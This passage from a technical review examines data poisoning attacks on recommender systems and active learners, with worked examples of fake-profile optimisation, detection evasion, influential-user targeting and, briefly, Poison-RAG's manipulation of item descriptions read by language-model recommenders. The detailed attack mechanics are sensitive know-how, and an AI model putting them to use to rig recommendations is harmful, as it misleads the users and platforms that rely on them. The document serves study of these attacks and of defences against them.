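where the sums run over everyone who rated the film. Suppose λ = 1 and eight genuine users, each with u = 1, have rated the film −1. Then v = −8/9, or about −0.89, and the recommender predicts −0.89 for any other user with u = 1. The film's producer adds two fake users who both rate it +1.

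| Genuine raters (u = 1, r = −1) | Fake raters (r = +1) | v |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | −0.89 |
| 8 | 2 with u = 1 | −0.55 |
| 8 | 2 with u = 2 | −0.24 |
| 2 | none | −0.67 |
| 2 | 2 with u = 2 | +0.18 |

Doubling u makes the same two ratings much more effective. A user's rating fits exactly when v = r/u, and the fit gives this value weight u². Two fake users with u = 2 therefore have as much weight as the eight genuine ones together. But doubling u also lowers the value they pull v towards from 1 to 0.5, so raising u helps only up to a point. Against eight genuine raters, two fake users who rate the film +1 can raise v to at most about 0.06, at u ≈ 8.5. To raise it further, the attacker needs higher ratings or more accounts.

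The vector of a film with only two genuine raters is much easier to shift. In a system with 1,000 genuine users, two fake users are an attack fraction of only 0.2%, but they supply half of this film's ratings. A film's vector depends directly on the people who rated it, so the attack fraction for the whole system can be a poor measure of the danger to an obscure film. Because fake ratings change the item's vector, Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, look for unusual shifts in these vectors to detect them.

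### Where does a fake user's vector come from?

The attacker cannot simply enter u = 2. The recommender learns a fake user's u from the ratings in the profile, by the same kind of formula:

u = Σ v·r / (λ + Σ v²),

where the sums now run over the films that the user rated. Suppose the fake user gives +2 to four filler films that each have v = 0.5. If λ is again 1, then u = 4/2 = 2. The target film affects u as well. Adding its rating of +1, with v at −0.24, lowers u to about 1.83, and the recommender would then adjust v again in the next round.

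Filler ratings therefore serve a different purpose than they do against a neighbourhood method, where they make the fake user resemble Alice. Here they set how strongly the fake user pulls the target film's vector, and in which direction. When vectors have several entries, the attacker can choose fillers that point the fake user's vector the same way as the horror fans' vectors. The fake user's rating of the target film then raises its predicted ratings most for those fans, much as a segment profile does.

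If a fake user's filler ratings give it u = −1, a rating of −2 for the target adds (−1) × (−2) = +2 to the numerator for v, so a user with opposite tastes promotes the film by rating it low. The shilling rule of always giving the target the top rating would reduce the numerator for this profile, so calculating the ratings can help the attacker.

### Li and colleagues' attacker

Li and colleagues give their attacker perfect knowledge. For m genuine users, the attacker may add αm fake ones, each with at most B ratings between −Λ and Λ. The attacker solves

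maximise R( M̂( Θ(M̃; M) ), M )

over all permitted tables M̃ of fake ratings. Here M is the genuine table, Θ(M̃; M) is the model that the recommender learns from both tables together, M̂ contains that model's predictions for the genuine users, and R scores the result for the attacker. This is a two-level problem. The attacker maximises R on the outer level, but every choice of fake ratings sets off a second optimisation, in which the recommender fits its vectors to all the ratings.

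Li and colleagues define three scores:

- The availability score adds up the squared changes in the predictions for all the missing ratings.
- The integrity score adds up the genuine users' predicted ratings for chosen films, with a weight w for each film.
- The hybrid score is μ₁ times the availability score plus μ₂ times the integrity score.

The hybrid score covers several goals. If μ₂ is negative and w is positive, the attacker tries to lower a film's rating. If μ₁ is negative, the attacker tries to move the target while disturbing everything else as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

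At least with the scores as printed, an attacker who sets μ₁ = −1 and μ₂ = 1 would put far more effort into hiding than into promoting a film, even though the two weights are equal in size. Suppose there are 1,000 users and 1,700 films, with most of the 1.7 million cells empty. An average change of 0.05 per prediction makes the availability score about 4,250. Raising one film by 0.5 for every user, with w = 2, adds only 1,000 to the integrity score.

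The integrity score is also limited because it adds up predicted ratings instead of counting recommendations. Lam and Riedl had shown that the two can diverge. Against their item-based recommender, 100 average profiles raised predictions more than 25 did but put fewer targets in the top 40. Li and colleagues report average predicted ratings for the target, so their results don't show how many people the system would have recommended the film to.

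### Following the gradient

There are too many possible sets of fake ratings to try them all, so the attacker starts with random ratings and improves them step by step. Each step uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each fake rating would change the score. By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of how much the learned vectors change with each fake rating and how much the score changes with those vectors.

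The second factor is simple, since the score is an explicit formula in the predictions. The first is harder because the vectors are the output of a whole training run. Li and colleagues obtain it from the conditions that hold when training has finished, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. At that point, no small change to a vector can improve the fit. In the one-entry example, this means

v(λ + Σ u²) = Σ u·r.

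If one fake user's rating rises by a small amount, the right side grows by u times that amount, so v changes at the rate u/(λ + Σ u²). With eight genuine raters and two fake ones with u = 2, the rate is 2/17, or about 0.12. Raising one fake rating from 1 to 1.5 should raise v by about 0.06, which the attacker can calculate without retraining the recommender. For longer vectors, multiplying by the inverse of a small matrix replaces the division.

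The attack on alternating minimisation, called projected gradient ascent, then runs as follows:

1. Pick B films at random for each fake user and give them random ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the genuine and fake ratings.
3. Compute the gradient of the attacker's score from the trained vectors.
4. Move every fake rating a small step in the direction that raises the score.
5. Cut any rating outside the permitted range back to Λ or −Λ.
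6. Return to step 2 until the ratings stop changing.

The gradient is approximate. It holds the genuine users' vectors fixed, although a change in a film's vector would change them in the next round of training. It also leaves out the effect a filler rating has on the target film through the fake user's own vector. Because of this second omission, changing a filler rating has no effect on the integrity score according to the printed formulas for alternating minimisation, so the filler ratings would stay at their random starting values. The attacker would optimise only the target's rating and lose the advantage of moving u from 1 to 2. If the experiments used these formulas, a better attacker could probably have done more damage.

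Picking the films at random would also give the target very few ratings. The only value of B in the paper is 25, and a fake user who rates 25 of 1,700 films at random has a 1.5% chance of including the target, so 100 fake users would give it one or two ratings in total. Li and colleagues presumably added the target to the fake profiles in their integrity experiments. One reviewer raised a similar concern, that an attacker would choose particular items instead of random ones.

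The attack on nuclear-norm minimisation follows the same steps, but its gradient is harder to compute because the nuclear norm has no ordinary derivative where a pattern's strength reaches zero. Li and colleagues use a generalised version of the optimality conditions and add a small smoothing term where the resulting equations have no unique solution. They say that, to their knowledge, no one had previously described a systematic poisoning attack for a problem of this kind.

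### Imitating normal users

Real people rate popular films far more often than obscure ones, so fake users who pick films at random stand out. Li and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, which looks for ratings that are both harmful and typical. It assigns a set of fake ratings a probability proportional to

exp( −Σ (x_ij − ξ_j)² / (2σ_j²) + β·R ).

Here x_ij is fake user i's rating of film j, and ξ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that film's genuine ratings. The first term favours ratings near the film's mean, the second favours ratings that do more damage, and β sets the balance between them.

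The attacker samples from this distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It works like the gradient steps above, except that each step also pulls the ratings towards the film's mean and adds random noise. For example, if a film has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and raising a fake rating of it by 1 always raises R by 1, then with β = 0.6 the fake ratings centre on 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. With β = 0, they centre on 0.5 and resemble Lam and Riedl's average profiles.

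During the search, each fake user has a rating for every film. At the end, the attacker keeps only the B ratings with the largest absolute values, which may explain why the profiles favour popular films. Li and colleagues compute a film's mean rating, ξ_j, by dividing by the number of all genuine users, not just those who rated it. If empty cells count as 0, a film that half the users rated 1.5 has a mean of 0.75, and one that 1% rated 1.5 has a mean of 0.015. The obscure film will rarely be among a fake user's largest ratings unless it is the target.

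The imitation attack also removes the problem of picking films at random, because the attacker will usually keep the rating for a strongly pushed target. In a pure integrity attack with the gradient as printed, though, the attacker's score affects only the target's rating. The filler ratings are drawn at random around each film's mean, so the result is close to a hand-designed average profile with a calculated rating for the target.

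### The MovieLens experiments

Li and colleagues used a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, and kept users with at least 20 ratings. They ran the attack on alternating minimisation with different percentages of fake users. Nuclear-norm minimisation takes more computation, so they used a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films for it. For comparison, they tried a uniform attack, in which fake users give random ratings to random films.

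They measured the availability attack by the root mean square error, or RMSE, between the recommender's predictions with and without the attack.

Projected gradient ascent produced the largest RMSE, followed closely by the imitation attack, and the uniform attack produced the smallest. The RMSE was slightly smaller when the attacker also wanted to lower one film's rating than when the attacker aimed only to disrupt the system.

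For the integrity attack, the target was a random film with an average predicted rating of about 0.8, and the weight w was 2. Both computed attacks raised its rating more than uniform profiles did. The paper gives figures for the opposite goal, lowering the rating:

| Attacker's goal, against alternating minimisation | μ₁ | μ₂ | Target's average predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 0.8 |
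| Lower the target, ignore side effects | 0 | −1 | about −0.3 |
| Lower the target, limit side effects | −1 | −1 | about −0.1 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the first attack would lower the film's rating from 3.8 to 2.7. Limiting the side effects reduced this 1.1-point drop by 0.2 points. Nuclear-norm minimisation gave similar results.

### Did the imitation work?

To see whether a defender could spot the fake users, Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare the films that fake and genuine users had rated. A low p-value means that a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely to arise by chance. Projected gradient ascent gave a p-value below 0.05, so a defender could tell the two groups apart. The imitation attack gave a p-value above 0.7 with β = 0.6. A higher β did more damage but lowered the p-value.

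The imitation attack therefore passed this test while doing slightly less damage, but the test was easy to pass. A paired t-test checks only whether the average difference between two sets of matched numbers is zero, so two quite different patterns of rated films could pass it. A high p-value also doesn't prove that the groups are alike. Li and colleagues used this same p-value to choose β, so the attacker knew exactly what the defender would check. They did not try the attack against a detector built to find fake profiles.

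### The reviewers' objections

The conference published six reviews of the paper by Li and colleagues, and three of the reviewers thought it assumed the attacker knew too much. One asked what would happen if the attacker had only some users' ratings or a few statistics about them. Another wanted an analysis of different partial views of the data. The third called perfect knowledge of the algorithm unrealistic, noted the lack of defensive tactics for the system's designer, and recommended rejection.

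Li and colleagues admit that assuming the attacker has complete knowledge "seems extreme", but defend the assumption with the same worst-case argument that researchers make for clustering attacks. Their response persuaded one reviewer, who still added that the most powerful attacks need only minimal capabilities.

The same reviewer's more damaging objection was that, in the availability attacks, the computed profiles had little more effect than uniform ones until fake users reached 10% or even 15% (attack fractions of 9.1% and 13.0%, if the percentages are relative to genuine users). With all 138,000 users in the data, 10% would mean 13,800 fake accounts. At 25 ratings each, they would supply about 345,000 ratings, close to the number from Lam and Riedl's 100 fake profiles, but the attacker would have to open 13,800 accounts unnoticed instead of 100.

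The reviewer also called the uniform attack a strawman. Someone who wants to promote a film would not rate films at random, and would at least rate that one. Shilling research had offered better comparisons for over ten years. Li and colleagues cite some of this work and object that such attacks could not be optimised for a particular algorithm, but they did not test average, bandwagon or segment profiles. Their results show that fake users can greatly shift a factorisation-based recommender, but not how much an attacker gains by calculating the profiles, which is the supposed benefit of full knowledge. *Reverse Attack*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, later treated the recommender as a black box instead.

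## What can attackers do to later recommenders with less knowledge?

In 2016, Li and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge. Later researchers assumed less and less, until some attackers could see only the recommendations shown to their own accounts. Most later attackers try to get an item into the short list that each user sees, whereas the 2016 attacker tried to shift predicted ratings.

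### Choosing which users to sway

In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked matrix factorisation and measured the hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose ten recommendations include the target item.

The hit ratio changes in jumps, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Fang and colleagues replace it with a smooth score. For each user, and for each item i in that user's top ten, the score is

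g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_t)/b)),

where r_i and r_t are the predicted ratings of item i and of the target. It is close to 1 when item i is well ahead of the target and close to 0 when the target is ahead. The attacker minimises the sum of these scores. The experiments set b to 0.01, which makes the score almost flat unless the two predictions are within about 0.1 of each other. The gradient therefore comes almost entirely from users whose top ten the target narrowly misses.

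Filler ratings matter more under this score than under the 2016 integrity score because lowering a competing item's predicted rating now helps the target. The gradient printed for the 2016 score omitted filler ratings.

The attacker does not try to sway all users, but only the 400 whose own ratings have the most effect on the predictions for the target. Finding them by deleting one rating at a time and retraining would take hundreds of thousands of training runs. An influence function estimates the effect of a deletion from a single trained model:

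change in prediction ≈ (1/|E|) · ∇rᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here |E| is the number of ratings, and ∇ℓ measures how strongly the deleted rating pulls on the trained vectors. H⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, converts this pull into a change in the vectors, and ∇r converts that into a change in the predicted rating. The attacker adds up the sizes of these changes over all of a person's ratings and picks the 400 people with the highest totals. Fang and colleagues prove that picking users greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Because their total is a plain sum over users, picking the 400 highest actually achieves the best possible total.

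The attacker builds the fake profiles one at a time. For each one, the attacker computes ratings with the gradient, keeps the 20 items with the highest computed ratings as fillers, and gives the target item the maximum rating. The attacker then replaces the computed filler ratings with random ones drawn around each item's mean, so that the profile looks normal. The optimisation therefore determines only which fillers to rate, and the result is close to an average shilling profile with carefully chosen fillers.

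### A rise of 150 times

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on 504,713 Yelp ratings by 11,534 users and 88,639 Amazon digital music ratings by 8,844 users. They averaged the hit ratio over ten random target items. The fake-user percentages are percentages of the number of genuine users, so 5% is an attack fraction of 4.8%.

| Attack | Yelp, 0.5% fake | Yelp, 1% | Yelp, 5% | Music, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
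| None | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.17% |
| Projected gradient ascent (2016) | 16.2% | 41.6% | 64.4% | 9.5% |
| Imitation attack (2016) | 17.6% | 41.0% | 64.3% | 10.2% |
| New attack, 400 random users | 16.5% | 41.7% | 65.3% | 9.4% |
| New attack, all users | 23.0% | 43.2% | 68.1% | 13.6% |
| New attack, 400 influential users | 22.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% | 15.2% |

With 0.5% fake users, or 58 accounts, the Yelp hit ratio rose to about 150 times its original value, taking the target item from about 17 users' lists to about 2,600. The multiple could be this large only because the starting value was tiny. An item that appears in 0.15% of lists could in principle rise 667-fold, while one already in 20% of lists could rise at most fivefold.

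Reporting gains as multiples also makes weak attacks look impressive. The 2016 projected gradient attack raised the same hit ratio 108-fold. Fang and colleagues describe their version of it as having each fake user give the target a high rating and rate random fillers, which is close to simple shilling. They didn't test random or average shilling profiles, but this baseline suggests that most of the rise came from the fake ratings of the target. The average item on Yelp had 20 ratings, so 58 fake ones would make up about three quarters of the total. Choosing the fillers carefully added another 6 percentage points at 0.5% fake users and about 4 at 5%.

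All these figures are for an attacker with perfect knowledge. In another test with 3% fake users, the attacker knew that the recommender used matrix factorisation, but saw only some of the ratings and had to guess the length of the vectors. The attack weakened as the attacker saw fewer ratings, but it still did better than the imitation attack. Guessing the wrong length made little difference.

### What earlier gradients left out

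Fang and colleagues' gradient holds the genuine users' vectors fixed, as the 2016 gradient did. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argue that shortcuts like this made injection attacks look weaker than they are. If X is the table of fake data, θ the trained model and L the attacker's loss, the chain rule gives

∇L = ∂L/∂X + (∂L/∂θ)(∂θ/∂X).

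The term ∂L/∂X is the direct effect, which exists only if the fake data appear in the formula for the predictions. The product after it is the training effect, which comes from the model learning different parameters. Tang and colleagues say that earlier studies ignored the training effect completely.

This criticism is slightly unfair to the 2016 attack and to Fang and colleagues' attack, which both calculate how an item's vector responds to a fake rating. Tang and colleagues count this response as a direct effect because alternating minimisation has a formula that gives an item's vector directly from its ratings. Many other recommenders have no such formula, so their direct effect is zero and the shortcut can't show the attacker how to change the fake ratings.

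Tang and colleagues compute the training effect exactly by tracing it back through every step of training, which they call unrolling. Suppose only one fake user has rated a film, the film's value v starts at 0, and each training step moves v halfway towards the fake rating r. After three steps v is 0.875r, so raising r by 1 raises v by 0.875. Unrolling only the last step treats the earlier value of v as fixed and gives 0.5 instead. Exact unrolling takes a lot of memory because the attacker has to store the whole model at every step.

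On an artificial dataset with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users (an attack fraction of 10%) and 300 items, an attacker who unrolled all 100 training steps got the target item into 56.8% of users' top tens. Unrolling only five steps gave 36.8%. The recommender's accuracy on genuine test items barely changed.

The 20-point gap is between two of Tang and colleagues' own variants, not between their attack and earlier ones. To compare with earlier attacks, they used Gowalla, a record of 13,100 users' visits to 14,000 venues. The attacker had the data but not the recommender under attack, so they prepared 131 fake users on a surrogate model and relied on the attack transferring. Unrolling a tenth of the training steps produced an attack that transferred well to all the recommenders tested, including neural ones and an item-based one. The older shortcut did much worse in most cases. Simple shilling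 profiles, which visit the targets and some random venues, worked against some recommenders but not others.

The Gowalla result supports the critique, but the two attacks also trained their surrogates differently, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference. When the surrogate was instead an autoencoder, a type of neural network, extra unrolling helped on the artificial data but generally not on Gowalla. Earlier work probably understated the threat, by an amount that depends on the surrogate and the recommender under attack.

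### Obscure items and missing clicks

Tang and colleagues also tested targets of different popularity. They promoted five venues at once and counted a hit if any of the five appeared in a user's top 50. The table shows the results against matrix factorisation.

| Popularity of the five targets | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after | Rise in percentage points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of venues | 10.14% | 14.05% | 3.91 | 1.4 |
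| Next 20% | 3.45% | 5.90% | 2.45 | 1.7 |
| Next 25% | 0.70% | 2.87% | 2.17 | 4.1 |
| Bottom half | 0.05% | 1.83% | 1.78 | 37 |

The least popular venues had by far the largest proportional increase but the smallest gain in users. Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote, which is true if the attacker cares about the number of people reached. But the pattern varied between recommenders. Against NCF, a neural recommender, the most popular venues gained only 0.8 points, less than any other group.

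These gains are much smaller than the Yelp results. With 1% fake users, Fang and colleagues got a single random item into 44% of top-ten lists, while Tang and colleagues got five obscure venues into 1.8% of top-fifty lists. Tang and colleagues used the better gradient but got the smaller effect, probably because the two recommenders treat missing data differently. Fang and colleagues' recommender learns only from existing ratings, so a few dozen top ratings can outweigh an item's genuine ones. Tang and colleagues' recommender learns from visits and treats each user's failure to visit a venue as weak evidence against it. The visits of 131 fake users therefore compete with weak negative evidence from thousands of genuine users who never went.

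Comparing the hit ratios in the two papers therefore doesn't show which attack is more effective. Tang and colleagues note that data such as clicks and purchases are much more common in real systems than explicit ratings, so an attacker shouldn't expect to match the Yelp figures on every system.

### Profiles from a generator

An attacker can also estimate the gradient by trial and error instead of calculating it. Christakopoulou and Banerjee combined this approach with machine-generated profiles in *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018), a preprint of a paper published in 2019.

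They started with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces fake profiles, and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. The design they borrowed was made for images, so they arranged each user's ratings of 1,682 films into a 29-by-58 grid of "pixels". After training, they drew 64 profiles from the generator, an attack fraction of 6.4% in the MovieLens dataset with 943 users and 1% in a larger one with 6,040.

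The attacker then adjusts these profiles as follows:

1. Retrain the recommender with the current profiles and record the attacker's loss.
2. Change the whole set of profiles slightly in one direction, retrain briefly and record the loss again.
3. Repeat this for several directions, such as five or thirty.
4. Combine the differences into an estimate of the gradient, and move the profiles in the direction that lowers the loss.
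5. Cut any rating outside the permitted range, and start again.

The recommender retrains for every trial, so the estimate includes how the users' vectors change in response. Tang and colleagues list this attack among those that ignore the training effect, but that criticism doesn't seem to apply here.

In most of the experiments, the attacker tried to demote films. For 53 of 55 users, the attacker pushed the top recommendation out of the user's top ten. Lowering a film's average predicted rating across everyone who had not rated it was much harder. The average fell by a full point for only 6 of 29 films, and for another 6 it did not fall at all.

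A less demanding approach was to target only the user with the highest predicted rating for the film. For *The Joy Luck Club*, this lowered the five highest predicted ratings by 8 points on average and raised the five lowest by about 6. Ratings only go up to 5, so changes this large suggest an unstable recommender, and this one had almost no penalty on long vectors (λ = 0.001). In later experiments on groups of films, with a penalty a hundred times larger, the most affected group's average prediction fell by 10.9%. The task was different, but this smaller change is probably a better guide to how an ordinary recommender would respond.

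Christakopoulou and Banerjee report that the fake profiles remained close to real ones. They compared how often real and fake users gave each film each possible rating, counting "not rated" as a rating. This test is easy to pass because the average user in the smaller dataset has rated only about 6% of the films. Blank profiles would score about 0.06 on one of their two measures, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

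The study relaxes only some of the 2016 assumptions. The attacker still has the ratings, knows the model and can retrain it at will. The paper has no shilling baseline, so it doesn't show whether hand-made profiles would have done as well.

Later generators use more data from real users. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) takes a real profile as a template and has a GAN fill in ratings for selected items. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) adds side features, which are information about a user other than ratings, and reports that the profiles still resist detection. Its first experiments inject 50 users with at most 36 ratings each into the same 943-user dataset, an attack fraction of 5%. The generators have improved, but a test on so few users is weak evidence of how they would perform against a service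 with millions.

### Learning from recommendations alone

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker can't see the recommender's algorithm and has to learn from its recommendations. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. Each action is choosing the next item for a fake user to click. The agent injects a batch of fake users, the recommender learns from their clicks, and the agent's reward depends on how often the target item appears in the resulting recommendations. If one pattern of clicks makes the target appear 12 times and another only 3 times, the agent becomes more likely to use the first pattern.

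A site with 10,000 items would give the agent 10,000 options at every click. Song and colleagues instead arrange the items in a tree, where the agent can reach any item by choosing between two branches about 14 times. They tested the method on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets.

*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) compared learned attacks with simple shilling on PinSage, a neural recommender that works on a graph of users and items. Fake users who clicked random items achieved almost nothing. Adding the target item to their profiles helped considerably, and PoisonRec, a learned attack, did better still. The paper's own learned attack, KGAttack, which also uses a graph of facts about the items, did best. The simple baselines didn't include average or segment profiles.

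The attacker needs a way to observe the reward. In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (2020), the attacker keeps a set of "pretend users" on the site and receives a reward when the target appears in their top recommendations. The fake profiles are copies of real people's profiles from another service, so the attacker doesn't have to invent normal behaviour.

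A low starting hit ratio makes this kind of learning harder. If the target appears in 0.15% of lists, an attacker watching 100 accounts will see it in none of them about 86% of the time. The agent can't tell a slightly better strategy from a useless one until some batch happens to work. Each trial also has to wait for the recommender to retrain. If a site retrains once a day, 500 trials take more than 16 months. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) lists inefficient use of data and unstable learning as weaknesses of these attacks.

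An attacker who knows little about a recommender can practise on a simulated one. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) trains its agent this way and uses influence estimates to avoid retraining the simulated recommender. This saves time, but the attacker needs data to build the simulator. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tried to do without the site's historical data and relied instead on what a social website shows publicly.

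### Graph and neural recommenders

Some recommenders treat ratings as links in a graph between users and items. To make recommendations for Alice, the software follows random links from her to an item, from there to another user, and so on, often returning to Alice. It then recommends the items it reaches most often, leaving out those she has already rated. Fake users' ratings add new routes to the item an attacker is targeting.

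Fang and colleagues added their method for choosing influential users to an earlier attack on such a recommender. On Yelp, with 0.5% fake users, the earlier attack raised the hit ratio from 0.23% to 13.6%, and the new version raised it to 15.1%. With 3% fake users, the new version did very slightly worse. Choosing influential users seems to matter less here than for matrix factorisation.

Neural recommenders make the gradient harder to calculate. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) trains a surrogate, called a poison model, to imitate the target recommender. The poison model predicts what each fake user would like, and the attacker uses these predictions to choose the filler items. In tests on three datasets, the attack still worked when the attacker didn't know the neural network's architecture and had only part of the data. It also outperformed existing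 attacks.

### Recommenders that read sequences and text

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next click from the order of earlier ones, so an attacker can also choose the order in which a fake user clicks. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) lists attacks on sequential recommenders that create their own training tasks from unlabelled click histories. New work on promoting items continued with *IndirectAD* (2025). In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) study attacks on how fairly a system treats people, which they describe as largely unexplored. Christakopoulou and Banerjee had earlier used fake users to nearly eliminate a small difference in prediction error between men and women, which hints that an attacker might be able to increase such a difference.

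Some recent recommenders give each item a short code and generate the next item's code piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks a recommender of this type and links the target to a trigger item in the user's history.

In one example, a customer has bought cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which is the trigger. The target is a metal clamp with the code 193–239–110. The codes of the gauge and the caliper both begin with 104. To recommend the clamp, the model has to generate a code that begins with 193, so the attacker has to influence this opening part, called the prefix. The example uses a prefix length of two and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Given the same purchase history, the poisoned model put the clamp in a different position from the unpoisoned one. The clamp wasn't in the prompt, so the change came from what the model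 had learned.

This single purchase history is an illustration and can't show how often the attack works. The overall hit ratio is also a poor measure of a triggered attack. If 0.1% of customers have bought the caliper, reaching every one of them raises the overall hit ratio by at most 0.1 percentage points. That may still satisfy the attacker, just as someone running a segment attack on horror fans doesn't mind if other viewers never see the film.

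Recommenders that use language models may also read item descriptions, which a seller can change without creating fake accounts. *Poison-RAG* attacks recommenders based on retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant text and passes it to a language model. The attacker changes films' tags and descriptions to promote obscure films and demote popular ones, without access to the recommender's internals. In tests on MovieLens, tailoring the tags to each film made the manipulation up to 50% more effective. As with the Yelp results, this gain is relative, so its practical size depends on the starting level.

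Attacks on item text don't fully fit the usual definition of data poisoning. If the recommender only retrieves the altered text when it answers a request, the attack doesn't change the language model. The attack fraction also doesn't measure the attacker's effort, because the attacker edits existing items and adds no users. A 1% attack that edits descriptions may take much more or less effort than one that adds fake accounts.

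## Can unlabelled data mislead a learner that also uses labels?

Unlike clustering software, a spam filter whose operator labels some of the messages has correct answers to learn from. Someone who can only send unlabelled messages cannot choose those labels, but in active learning they can influence which messages the operator labels. In semi-supervised learning, they can influence the labels that the model itself assigns to messages no person has read.

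### Twenty messages take all ten label requests

Active learning suits tasks where examples are easy to get but labels are hard to get. Lin (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, reports a method that reached 89% accuracy using only a third of the dataset on average. An active learner needs fewer labels because it requests labels only for examples that look informative, but an attacker can produce such examples.

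With two classes, uncertainty sampling picks the examples whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. With more classes, there are several ways to measure uncertainty. Margin sampling uses the gap between the two highest probabilities. If a classifier gives a photograph 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for fox, the margin is 0.05, so margin sampling picks this photograph before one with 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, where the margin is 0.84. Entropy sampling uses all the probabilities, through the sum −Σ p log p, which is largest when they are equal.

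Suppose a spam filter has a pool of 10,000 unlabelled messages, and its operator has time to label ten. An attacker wrote 20 of the 10,000, an attack fraction of 0.2%. If the filter chose messages at random, the ten would include 10 × 20/10,000 = 0.02 injected messages on average, so the attacker would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one labelled. But suppose the filter gives every injected message a spam probability between 0.499 and 0.501, while the most uncertain genuine message has 0.49. Uncertainty sampling would then select only injected messages, so the attacker would have written all ten new training examples.

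The filter in this example picks all ten messages at once. If it instead retrained after each label, its boundary between spam and legitimate mail would move, and it might no longer be uncertain about the remaining injected messages. The attacker would then have to spread messages over the places where the boundary might go, or add new ones between requests. Either way, the attacker needs a good idea of which messages the filter will classify with low confidence.

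### Harm without a single wrong label

Even if the operator labels all ten messages correctly, the filter may learn less than it would have if she had spent that time labelling genuine messages.

Correctly labelled messages can also make the filter worse by giving it a biased sample. Suppose that messages with six or more links are spam and all others are legitimate. The attacker writes ten messages, some long with six links and the rest short with five. Every label is correct, but a filter that also uses length will learn that long messages tend to be spam. It may then let through short spam with six links and block long legitimate messages with five.

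Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, directly attacked how an active learner chooses examples. They modelled the contest between attacker and learner as a game and proposed an adding attack and a deleting attack. In their experiments, both lowered the sampling efficiency of an active learner based on naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. The adding attack is more relevant to spam and malware, because an outsider can usually submit examples but not remove anyone else's.

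Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argue in *Adversarial Active Learning* that security systems need active learning more than most systems do, because attackers keep changing their methods and defenders need fresh labels to keep up. They also argue that active learning makes some existing weaknesses worse and rests on assumptions that create new ones.

An attacker can exploit each step of active learning. During selection, injected examples can displace genuine ones. During labelling, uncertainty sampling gives people the borderline cases, which they are most likely to mislabel. Retraining then carries the damage into later rounds, because each new model is used to select the next examples to label.

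The 2014 paper, a self-described open-problem paper, is mostly argument. It also introduces SALT, a software testbed for running experiments, and demonstrates an attack on a linear classifier with only two features.

In a 2017 review, Miller and colleagues (a different Miller) criticised that demonstration. They called it wholly unrealistic, even for an insider, that the attacker knew the true joint distribution of features and labels, which is enough to build the best possible classifier. The attacker also knew the classifier's exact boundary after every round of labelling. An outsider would need many test queries to learn it in the short time between rounds, and the number of queries grows with the number of features. The attack also seemed to depend on the labeller mislabelling the injected examples.

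### Testing the attack with a reliable labeller

Miller and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, in which the labeller followed a fixed, correct rule. They drew points from two overlapping clouds centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so the best boundary between the classes is the vertical axis. The learner was a linear support vector machine, which looks for the straight boundary with the widest margin between the classes. It started with five labelled points from each class and 190 unlabelled points, and it retrained after every new label.

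In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. Take every point in the pool and project it onto the learner's current boundary. These projections are the candidates, and the learner is as unsure as possible about all of them.
2. For each candidate, estimate how much its label would improve the learner, averaging over the labels it might receive.
3. Inject the candidate with the smallest expected improvement.

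After nine label requests in a single trial, the boundary had tilted away from the vertical, although every label was correct. Over ten trials with two features, uncertainty sampling did worse under attack for about the first 15 requests and then recovered, so the attack only delayed learning. Once the boundary is nearly right, an injected point on it may even help the learner refine it.

The fifteen injected points made up about 7% of all the points in this experiment. If the learner chose one in every round, as it did in the single trial, they also made up 60% of the 25 labelled points. An attack fraction calculated from the whole pool is therefore a poor measure of how much injected data an active learner trains on.

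The delay was much longer when the same kind of learner had to tell handwritten 5s from 6s, using 784 pixels as features. Uncertainty sampling chose the injected image every time, and went from the best strategy without an attack to the worst with one. Mixing uncertainty sampling with other ways of choosing images reduced the damage.

Some of the injected images looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. The labeller was a second support vector machine, trained on the whole dataset, so it always gave an answer. A person might have refused, since human labellers can reject examples they cannot classify with confidence, as Miller and colleagues note earlier in the review. Their attacker also still knew the learner's boundary after every round, which was one of the assumptions they had criticised. The experiment shows that the attack doesn't need labelling errors, but it is less clear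 that people would label such images.

### Different pictures, identical features

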